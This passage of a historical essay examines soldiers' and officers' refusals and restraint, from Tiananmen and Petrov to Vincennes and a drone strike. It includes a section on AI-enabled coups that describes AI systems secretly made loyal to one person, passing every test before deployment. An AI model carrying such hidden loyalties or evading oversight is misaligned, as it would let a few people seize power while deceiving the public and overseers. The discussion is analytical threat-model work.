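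Xu refused to lead them. For decades little was known outside the army about what he had said. According to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), a six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online on 25 November 2025. The New York Times reported the leak in December in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). English versions of the proceedings include Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) and Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), which dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

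Xu told the court that he had called the protests a mass political movement that needed a political solution. If the government had to use force, he thought the police would be enough, and if it had to bring in the army, the troops could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that the lines were clear in war, but that good and bad people were mixed together in Beijing. He had warned that anyone who carried out the order might become "a sinner of history". When his superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on, he telephoned it to Wang Fuyi, his army's political commissar, and said that he would not command the operation himself.

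Xu's reasons were mixed. He showed moral restraint in fearing a large-scale bloody conflict, but he also doubted that soldiers could tell whom to act against and thought that the country's leading bodies should discuss the decision first. As a defendant, he had good reason to sound cautious. He denied saying that it was inappropriate to issue such an order in the Party's name, one of the sharper remarks that witnesses attributed to him. His lawyer told the court that Xu had later said he was willing to take part. Still, Xu accepted that he had personally declined to carry out the order, and he stressed that he had not obstructed his unit.

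The authorities dismissed him and sent him to prison for five years, a sentence that *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters* calls relatively lenient. A West German court had given similar sentences to some of the men who obeyed at Józefów and afterwards. Fourteen members of Battalion 101 stood trial in 1967, and five received prison terms of five to eight years, which appeals reduced, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

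Other officers took command after Xu refused, and his army still went into Beijing. Residents blocked the first columns on 20 May by surrounding their trucks, which probably delayed the operation more than Xu's refusal did. On the night of 3 June the troops forced their way in and opened fire on civilians, as NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts. The 38th was among the units that fired. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

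### When refusal spreads

Both governments seem to have worried more about a refusal influencing others than about the refusal itself. Goldhagen knew of no German who had suffered serious punishment for declining to kill Jews, and Browning found that no defendant in the postwar trials could document such a case. But men in the killing units who urged others not to shoot did face courts-martial, for defeatism and undermining morale. At Xu's trial, the prosecutor accused him of emboldening the protesters. He read out foreign news reports of Xu's defiance and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called Xu a hero of democracy.

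Such governments were afraid of what happened in Russia in 1917. On 11 March, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the capital. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their captain, and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade other regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers were in revolt. The tsar abdicated three days later.

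Refusal also played a part in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, four months after the killings in Beijing. East German authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen to face a march of about 70,000 people. Some militiamen stayed away, local party officials joined a public appeal for calm, and the security forces let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Leipzig is a less certain example than Petrograd because the commanders also faced a far larger crowd than they expected and had no clear order from Berlin.

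A lone refuser seldom stops an operation, because the ruler can ask someone else. If each officer has an independent 15% chance of refusing, the chance that the first three asked will all refuse is 0.15³, or about one in 300. A policeman in Battalion 101 reasoned similarly when investigators asked why he had not taken up Trapp's offer. He answered in part that the Jews would not have escaped even if he had.

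The calculation fails when people refuse because others have. Most of Milgram's volunteers stopped giving shocks once two others had refused, and at Józefów the rest of the twelve came forward only after the first man. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how much can depend on one person in such cases. If the first of 100 soldiers will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if he sees one refusal, the third if he sees two, and so on, all 100 end up refusing. If the second soldier instead needs to see two refusals, only the first man refuses, although the other 99 soldiers are the same as before.

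The low rate of refusal at Józefów may understate how many of the men would have joined a larger refusal. The effect of a refusal also depends on how many willing people the operation needs. A massacre of unarmed villagers needs only a few dozen, so a ruler can do without everyone else. Holding a hostile city takes many thousands, so a refusal by even a third of the garrison could make it impossible.

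### Obedient machines and seizures of power

The failure of individual refusals at Józefów does little to weaken Human Rights Watch's 2012 warning about dictators with robot troops, because that warning relies on cases like Petrograd. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the warning much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If AI could do all those jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person.

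The loyalty could be open or hidden. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to him, and they pass every test before armies deploy them. Once such a ruler is in power, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also do without the allies who helped in the coup.

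History only partly supports the argument. Rulers already get round reluctant soldiers by dismissing officers, as in Beijing, or by choosing loyal units. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Automation would therefore remove a check that often fails, but the check is still valuable because soldiers who refuse together can decide who governs a country.

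Disobedient soldiers can also destroy a legitimate government, as when officers overthrow an elected president. Machines that reliably obeyed the constitution could not be used in such a coup. Automating an army could therefore make a coup by generals harder while making one by a president easier. The effect depends largely on whose commands the machines follow when two authorities disagree.

The argument is also strongest for a fully automated force. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots capable of soldiers' physical work. A less advanced force would still need people to repair, supply and program it, and they could refuse. But a ruler who needs only 50 technicians can choose each of them for loyalty, instead of relying largely on whoever is serving, as a ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers must.

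### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Engineers could try to build refusal into the machines, and language models already decline some harmful requests. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, and having independent groups test it in many scenarios before any army deploys it. It also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would then deal with a domestic uprising, so mass refusal would still be possible where it matters most. Orders to large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials, and perhaps a court could veto them.

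The table applies these proposals, and one stricter rule, to the orders of 1942 and 1989.

| Rule for the machine | Józefów, 1942 | Beijing, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the law as the state's own authorities interpret it | Complies, because the killing was state policy | Complies, because the government had declared martial law |
| Never fire on the country's own citizens | Complies, because the victims were Polish Jews | Refuses |
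| Act only if several officials approve | Complies if every official is willing | Refuses if Xu is one of them and the leaders cannot replace him |
| Never kill unarmed civilians | Refuses | Refuses if it can pick out the unarmed people in a mixed crowd |

Obeying the state's law would not have helped in either place, since a military court convicted Xu for disobeying the order to enforce martial law. Requiring several approvals is more promising. Xu's superiors could bypass him because the operation did not need his consent. If it had, his refusal alone could have kept the 38th Group Army's weapons out of the city. But a ruler can still get approval by replacing an official who refuses, so at least one approver would have to be someone the ruler cannot remove, such as a judge.

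A machine's refusal would have one great advantage over a soldier's, because copies of the same system tend to respond alike when given the same order and information. If a ruler replaced a copy that refused, the new one would probably refuse too, and nobody would have to take the risk of refusing first. The same similarity makes failure more dangerous, because if somebody got one copy to accept an unlawful order, the others would probably accept it too, with no stubborn 10% still refusing. This is one reason Forethought wants armies to buy from several independent suppliers.

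Someone also has to decide what counts as unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each declare the other's orders illegal. A machine may have little information about recent events beyond what its operators give it, and they can lie. Forethought considers letting the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but this would give the writers too much power. If the machines deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Letting each system interpret the text for itself might leave loopholes that nobody foresaw. Forethought does not claim to have a solution, and mainly recommends a very large effort to find and test the difficult cases in advance.

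A leader who wants obedient weapons could also try to have the refusals removed. Forethought hopes that contracts with suppliers, oversight by legislatures and a broad political consensus would make this difficult. Engineers would have to retrain the machines and might refuse to do so, as Xu refused his order. But they would be easier to replace than an army, and the leader might not need them if AI had already taken over AI development.

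## Nuclear alarms and the officers who held back

Unlike the policemen at Józefów, who knew exactly whom their commander wanted them to kill, an officer on nuclear watch may have only minutes to work out whether an attack is happening. The usual examples of people who prevented a nuclear war by holding back are two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. Petrov dismissed a computer's warning of American missiles in 1983, and many accounts credit Arkhipov with stopping a submarine captain from firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

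### What Petrov saw and why he doubted it

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Within minutes the computer had reported five American missiles and changed the alert to "missile strike". It rated the reliability of the warning as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

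The likely cause was sunlight, according to the reconstruction in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight coming off the earth. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and an air base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches.

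Most of the reasons Petrov gave for his decision were about the facts. He believed the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not with just five missiles. Other specialists watching the missile fields told him they had seen nothing. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either, although it could detect missiles only some time after they took off. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly.

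He was less consistent about whether he had a moral reason. In 2015 he told a TIME reporter that he had put the odds at 50-50 and "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war" (Shuster, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, 2017). But the same year he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer was (The Times of Israel, *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, 2015). A year later he again gave a moral reason, saying he had told himself that he would not cause a third world war even if he went to prison for it, though he thought the idea of a pacifist soldier absurd (GBH, *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War*, 2017). All three interviews took place more than thirty years after the alarm, when prizes and a film had already made him a hero.

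Both versions could be partly true, because at even odds doubt alone does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *M* the harm of dismissing a real attack and *F* the harm of confirming a false one. Confirming is the better choice only if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

When *p* is 0.5, this reduces to *M* > *F*. If Petrov had dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost some minutes of warning, since the radars would soon have picked up the warheads. Confirming a false alarm might have helped to start a war. He had to compare those harms, and dread of causing millions of deaths may well have influenced him.

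A machine could make the same comparison if its designers gave it values for *M* and *F*. It could also use the argument about five missiles. Suppose the odds of a real attack are even before anyone counts the missiles. If a real first strike would begin with so few only 1% of the time, and a fault would produce such a low count half the time, the probability of a real attack falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%. (The two inputs are invented.)

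Soviet engineers built some of this doubt into the system only after the alarm had exposed the problem. The next year they apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once, and they added filters, according to Forden and colleagues. The computer in use that night had no such safeguards. Petrov could draw on knowledge its designers had left out, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. This is a good argument for having a person check a new warning system, but it concerns errors of fact and does not depend on a reluctance to kill.

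Restraint also depends on who is on duty. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

### What Petrov could decide

Petrov could not launch anything. His bunker reported its assessment to the command centre of the early-warning army, which was under the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The satellite warnings may have reached the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information.

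The BBC says a Soviet counterstrike would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. But Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar to confirm it. What is known of Soviet planning supports Dvorkin. The forces prepared mainly to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, and an alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, this command would have unlocked the chain of control so that a launch order could pass through it.

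A preliminary command would have been dangerous in such a tense autumn, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done next. But several other people would have had a chance to catch the mistake. Petrov's decision not to confirm a warning was different from Xu Qinxian's refusal to lead an attack.

### Conflicting accounts of submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The temperature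 in B-59's compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air.

The commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, and the public learned of it only in 1995. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gives his account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. He says the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and became furious. Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and surfaced.

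Other submariners describe a second crisis after B-59 surfaced. An American aircraft flew low over the conning tower, switched on its searchlights and fired alongside the boat. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered an emergency dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer carrying a searchlight then got stuck in the hatch. In the National Security Archive (2022) account, this kept Savitsky from getting below. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's version, as reported by Peace News, Savitsky had already gone below, and the delay kept Arkhipov on the tower. In both accounts, Arkhipov had time to see that the Americans were signalling. In Plokhy's version, the signal was an apology.

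| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied | What stopped the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Inside B-59 | While submerged | Savitsky calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator | Inside B-59 | While submerged, and again after surfacing | The second time, Arkhipov saw the signal and told Savitsky to stop |
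| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine | After surfacing | Arkhipov saw the signal and calmed Savitsky |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Does not mention any order | The officers realised that the aircraft was firing past them |

Arkhipov was the only one of these witnesses on the tower, and he said the least. His 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, omits both the nuclear torpedo and his own part in the events. His silence is weak evidence that nothing happened, because he was angry about the newspaper article that broke the story and considered it an attack on the Soviet armed forces.

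Judging by his shipmates' testimony, Savitsky probably ordered the nuclear torpedo readied at least once, but how far the order got is less clear. Ketov said it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's history, quotes Leonenko relaying it. The two men may have been describing different moments.

The evidence is weakest for the famous scene in which three officers vote and Arkhipov alone says no. Orlov describes a consultation without a vote, and Plokhy does not confirm one, according to Arms Control Wonk. Arkhipov probably helped calm Savitsky, but whether he had a formal veto will remain uncertain at least until Russia opens its files.

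### Arkhipov's reasons, and a machine's

None of these accounts gives a moral reason for Arkhipov's actions. On the tower, he noticed a signal that Savitsky had missed and told him about it. Arkhipov himself explained that using weapons depended on whether the gunfire counted as an armed attack. He added that if Savitsky had dived at the first shots, nobody on board would have considered whether the aircraft was firing at the submarine or around it.

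Fear of dying could also restrain a captain. On a sister submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov reportedly ordered his crew to arm their nuclear torpedo but relented after his political officer objected. He said "we would go up with it", according to The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World*. Shumkov later said he had only wanted to impress Moscow.

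A machine might have been safer than Savitsky. According to the National Security Archive, the captains' oral instructions allowed them to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Nobody holed B-59, so software that applied this rule literally would not have fired. Heat, exhaustion and fear of disgracing the navy would not have affected it either. Arkhipov helped to remove a danger that Savitsky's anger had created, so it is hard to credit the crew as a whole with adding restraint.

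A machine following a looser rule would have been more dangerous. The written instructions allowed conventional weapons to be used only on an order from the navy's commander or if the submarine came under armed attack. If the same rule had covered the nuclear torpedo, a machine would have had to tell warning fire from aimed fire while an aircraft shot more than 300 shells past the tower. Modern software could probably read an apology sent by signal lamp, but its designers would have to make it treat the apology as evidence that the gunfire was not an attack.

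### The alarms that nobody remembers

Petrov and Arkhipov are famous because their alarms ended safely and each story has a hero, but most alarms had no hero and involved little danger. According to a Senate report cited in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led American command centres to confer by telephone in 1979 and 1980. Fewer than 100 a year looked like a possible threat to North America. The military estimated that computers also generated false warnings two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these before June 1980.

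In most nuclear alarms nobody was about to attack, so the absence of an attack doesn't by itself show restraint. To estimate a stopping rate, a researcher would need to know how many alarms would have led to an attack without a human decision, and in how many of those a person prevented it. Nobody knows either number. Nor can anyone test what would have happened if one of Petrov's colleagues had been on duty instead, or if a computer had reported directly to the General Staff.

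The American alarms of June 1980 show that people can follow a faulty display even when they have good evidence against it. On 3 June a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then, eighteen seconds later, 200. Satellites and radars had detected no attack, but the duty controller sent crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Officers at the Pentagon later escalated the alert, although by then every command post reportedly believed the data were false, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The incident lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the same fault recurred, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft. A faulty 47-cent chip caused both alarms. Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

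The episode could count as a success, because no one launched a weapon and starting engines was reversible, or equally as a failure, because the operators trusted random numbers over their own sensors.

The record of nuclear alarms also has survivorship bias. Suppose, for illustration, that five alarms each depended on one officer's decision. The probability that all five end safely is 95% if officers decide correctly 99% of the time, and still 17% if they decide correctly only 70% of the time. Had one of the five gone wrong, few people might have survived to study it, so people in a world that has avoided nuclear war will see a perfect record in either case. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival.

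The record is less one-sided for mistakes that kill hundreds of people. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a fighter from his own service, the Soviet Air Defence Forces, shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. Anyone who cites that September as evidence of Soviet officers' restraint should also count the airliner.

### Officials in games and the public in a survey

Games and surveys avoid part of the selection problem, because researchers can study people who choose a nuclear strike as well as those who refuse. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines declassified records of some two dozen war games that senior American officials and officers played during the Cold War. In such games, teams decide how their government will respond to a fictional crisis, and a control group then tells them what happened next.

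Pauly found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons because they feared nuclear retaliation, worried about reputation, or thought conventional weapons would work better. The records are more useful than recollections from decades later because they preserve what players argued at the time. But the players knew that no one would die, and the scenarios changed from game to game, so it is hard to isolate which factors affected the players' decisions. Researchers can rerun an identical crisis many times with language models, which they can't do with a group of generals.

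Moral objections may have been stronger than the recorded reasons suggest. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 article on games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, describes analysts who did not treat nuclear war lightly, many of whom had fled or lived through the Second World War. Officials accustomed to strategic language might have expressed a moral objection as a worry about reputation. Even a purely selfish worry about reputation depends partly on other people thinking nuclear attacks are wrong.

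Ordinary Americans seemed much less reluctant in a survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). The polling company YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a story modelled on the decision to bomb Japan in 1945. In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades and loses 10,000 troops before its advance stalls. The president can push on to Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Sagan and Valentino randomly varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill.

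| Attack on Mashhad | Expected civilian deaths | Respondents who preferred it to continuing the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

In both nuclear versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president chose the strike, including some who would have preferred the invasion. Raising the civilian deaths from 100,000 to two million reduced the preference for bombing by only eight percentage points, though the strike would then kill 100 Iranian civilians for each American soldier it was expected to save. The conventional attack was more popular than the nuclear one with the same death toll, so respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but most accepted the killing of 100,000 civilians.

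Pauly's officials and these respondents were different people in different decades. The notice for Pauly's Belfer Center seminar, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A respondent at home also has no allies to face and no responsibility for the result, whereas officials in a game have colleagues watching and may have to defend their choice.

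The two groups also faced different choices. Concerns about retaliation, reputation and military usefulness gave the officials practical reasons to hold back. Sagan and Valentino's scenario largely removed those reasons, because Iran could not answer with nuclear weapons and the strike offered a way out of an invasion that would kill many American soldiers. Neither study gave both groups the same scenario. Officials might have approved of bombing Mashhad too, and the survey respondents might have been cautious in a crisis with the Soviet Union.

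If the officials held back mainly for practical reasons, their record is weak evidence of how a drone operator would behave, because the operator seldom has to fear retaliation or doubt that the missile will work.

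## Trained crews who attacked the wrong target: Vincennes, Patriot and Uruzgan

On 3 July 1988, five years after a Soviet fighter shot down the South Korean airliner, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. In February 2010, American helicopters in the Afghan province of Uruzgan fired on three vehicles full of civilians after a drone crew reported them as hostile.

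In all three cases, trained people with the authority to hold fire took part in the decision, and nobody had ordered them to kill civilians or allies. They attacked because they misidentified the target.

### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

Flight 655, an Airbus on a short scheduled trip to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The cruiser's Aegis system, which used radars, computers and displays to track aircraft and direct missiles at them, also recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry behind the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), could therefore compare the crew's memories with what their consoles had shown.

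| | Recorded data | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Civilian or military (Mode III) | Also a military code (Mode II) that pointed to an F-14 fighter |
| Height at launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, three to four miles off its centre | Leaving the airway and moving into an attack position |

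The military code came up because a sailor mishandled the equipment used to identify aircraft. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a warship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the sailor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds he left a separate IFF indicator searching the area around the airport. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s had used, so the sailor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the captain's large screen. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

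The crew reported the aircraft's altitude correctly until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began announcing, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking. The large screens could not display altitude, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the adviser would have exposed the mistake. The adviser said that data meant nothing to him at that moment "because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

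Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but when it did, he waited, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. One man jumped up and told him it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airline pilot did not answer the ship's radio warnings, probably because he was busy with the climb and not listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft.

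### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Some later writers treat the disaster as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment on how far military cadets accept an algorithm's advice, says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and cites the crew's rejection of that identification as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. A similar reading appeared within weeks of the disaster, when Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported leaks that blamed overwrought sailors for misreading the radar data.

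The official record supports only part of this. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that if Rogers had relied on its data alone, he "might not have engaged". But Aegis supplied a height, a speed, a course and a transponder code, and people had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the civilian code and followed airline routes, so the code did not settle the matter either. An operator first labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". Nothing in the US Department of Defense report indicates that a screen ever showed the word "airliner" for the crew to reject.

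The crew relied on what their colleagues were saying and neglected the machine's sound data. The adviser never looked at the height. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have mixed up the figures for height and range, or called out ranges that others took for heights. This was not algorithm aversion, which would require the crew to have weighed the machine's data and preferred their own judgement.

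Reading the data correctly might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and even without the F-14 label it would have remained an assumed enemy that ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw much the same data. Two of them judged the aircraft to be a pilgrim flight, and the captain decided it was no threat. This is only weak evidence against Crowe's view, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides.

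### Patriot crews who trusted a wrong label

Unlike Aegis, the Patriot system classified the objects it tracked. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's descent fit the computer's criteria for such missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), these criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was likely to have.

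Several safeguards failed at once. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace around them. They saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them and had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died. The British board concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its path changed. American investigators found no negligence and said that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived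 Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot, in his F/A-18. Robert Riggs, a reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shoot-down, describes the incident in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004), relying partly on unnamed army sources. He writes that a screen showed White's jet as a ballistic missile about to hit the battery, and that several batteries seemed to be tracking it. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the battery to switch its launchers to "operate", which began a sequence that led to an automated launch. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone had checked. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks 2004) reported that a military investigation had traced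 the death to operators at two Patriot batteries.

It is hard to tell whether the soldiers were in the loop. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that a battery needed permission from its tactical control officer before engaging, which would put a human in the loop. In Riggs's account, though, the order to ready the launchers served as that permission, and the system would then fire unless somebody stopped it within seconds.

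The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, thought a largely automatic protocol and operators who trusted the software would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a small error rate makes an alarm unreliable. The table uses invented error rates and assumes that the system detects all nine missiles.

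| Friendly sorties mislabelled as missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, a soldier who trusted the label would usually have been right, because 96% of alarms would have been real at an error rate of one in 1,000. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

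### How a drone crew's reports made a convoy hostile

People, not software, labelled the convoy in Uruzgan. On 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was on the ground near the village of Khod when three vehicles appeared. The team's commander was about seven miles away and could not see them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). A Predator drone filmed the vehicles, analysts in Florida studied the video and typed their conclusions to the drone's crew in Nevada, and the crew described the convoy to the team by radio. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of these conversations, in which Americans tried for more than four hours to decide whether the convoy was friendly.

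The watchers read ordinary behaviour as hostile. Observant Muslims pray at dawn whichever side they are on, but when the travellers stopped to do so, the Americans took it as a sign that they were Taliban, according to Aussie Observer's *No way to win war* (2011).

At 7:38 the Predator pilot told the team that the analysts had counted 21 "military age males", no women and two possible children. Someone asked whether that meant "teenagers or toddlers", as quoted in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011). The count came to 23 people, but the vehicles held more than 30. The helicopter crews who carried out the attack heard about 21 men of military age and three weapons, but nothing about children or adolescents, according to Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015).

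Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the army, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). He also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* later reported that both the Predator pilot and the army captain who called in the attack had disregarded the analysts' warnings about children.

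McHale credited the ground commander with patience for letting the situation develop for several hours. But those hours mostly brought more reports from people who already thought the convoy was hostile. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that draws on the army's investigation, says ominous exchanges between the drone crew and the team's air controller gave this reading "interpretive momentum". In Florida the analysts' commander doubled up every position, so more people watched the same narrow view from the drone's camera.

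The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. Other American counts put the dead at 15 or 16, but the army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that after the first salvo, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested there were women in the convoy, and stopped firing. This is some of the clearest evidence of restraint in the three cases. The crews were willing to kill insurgents, but they stopped once they thought they were shooting at civilians. Many people were already dead by then, although the crews stopped within moments of recognising the victims, whether out of conscience or because the rules required it.

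In *Compliance trap*, Holder (2022) uses the strike to criticise the assumption that civilians will be safe enough if armed forces comply with the laws of war. A crew that mistakes a family for a group of fighters can believe it is following every rule.

### How expectation and stress shape what people see

The three mistakes began in different places, and the crews had very different amounts of time.

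| | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Uruzgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong reading | The crew, despite sound data | The computer's classification | The drone crew's interpretation of video |
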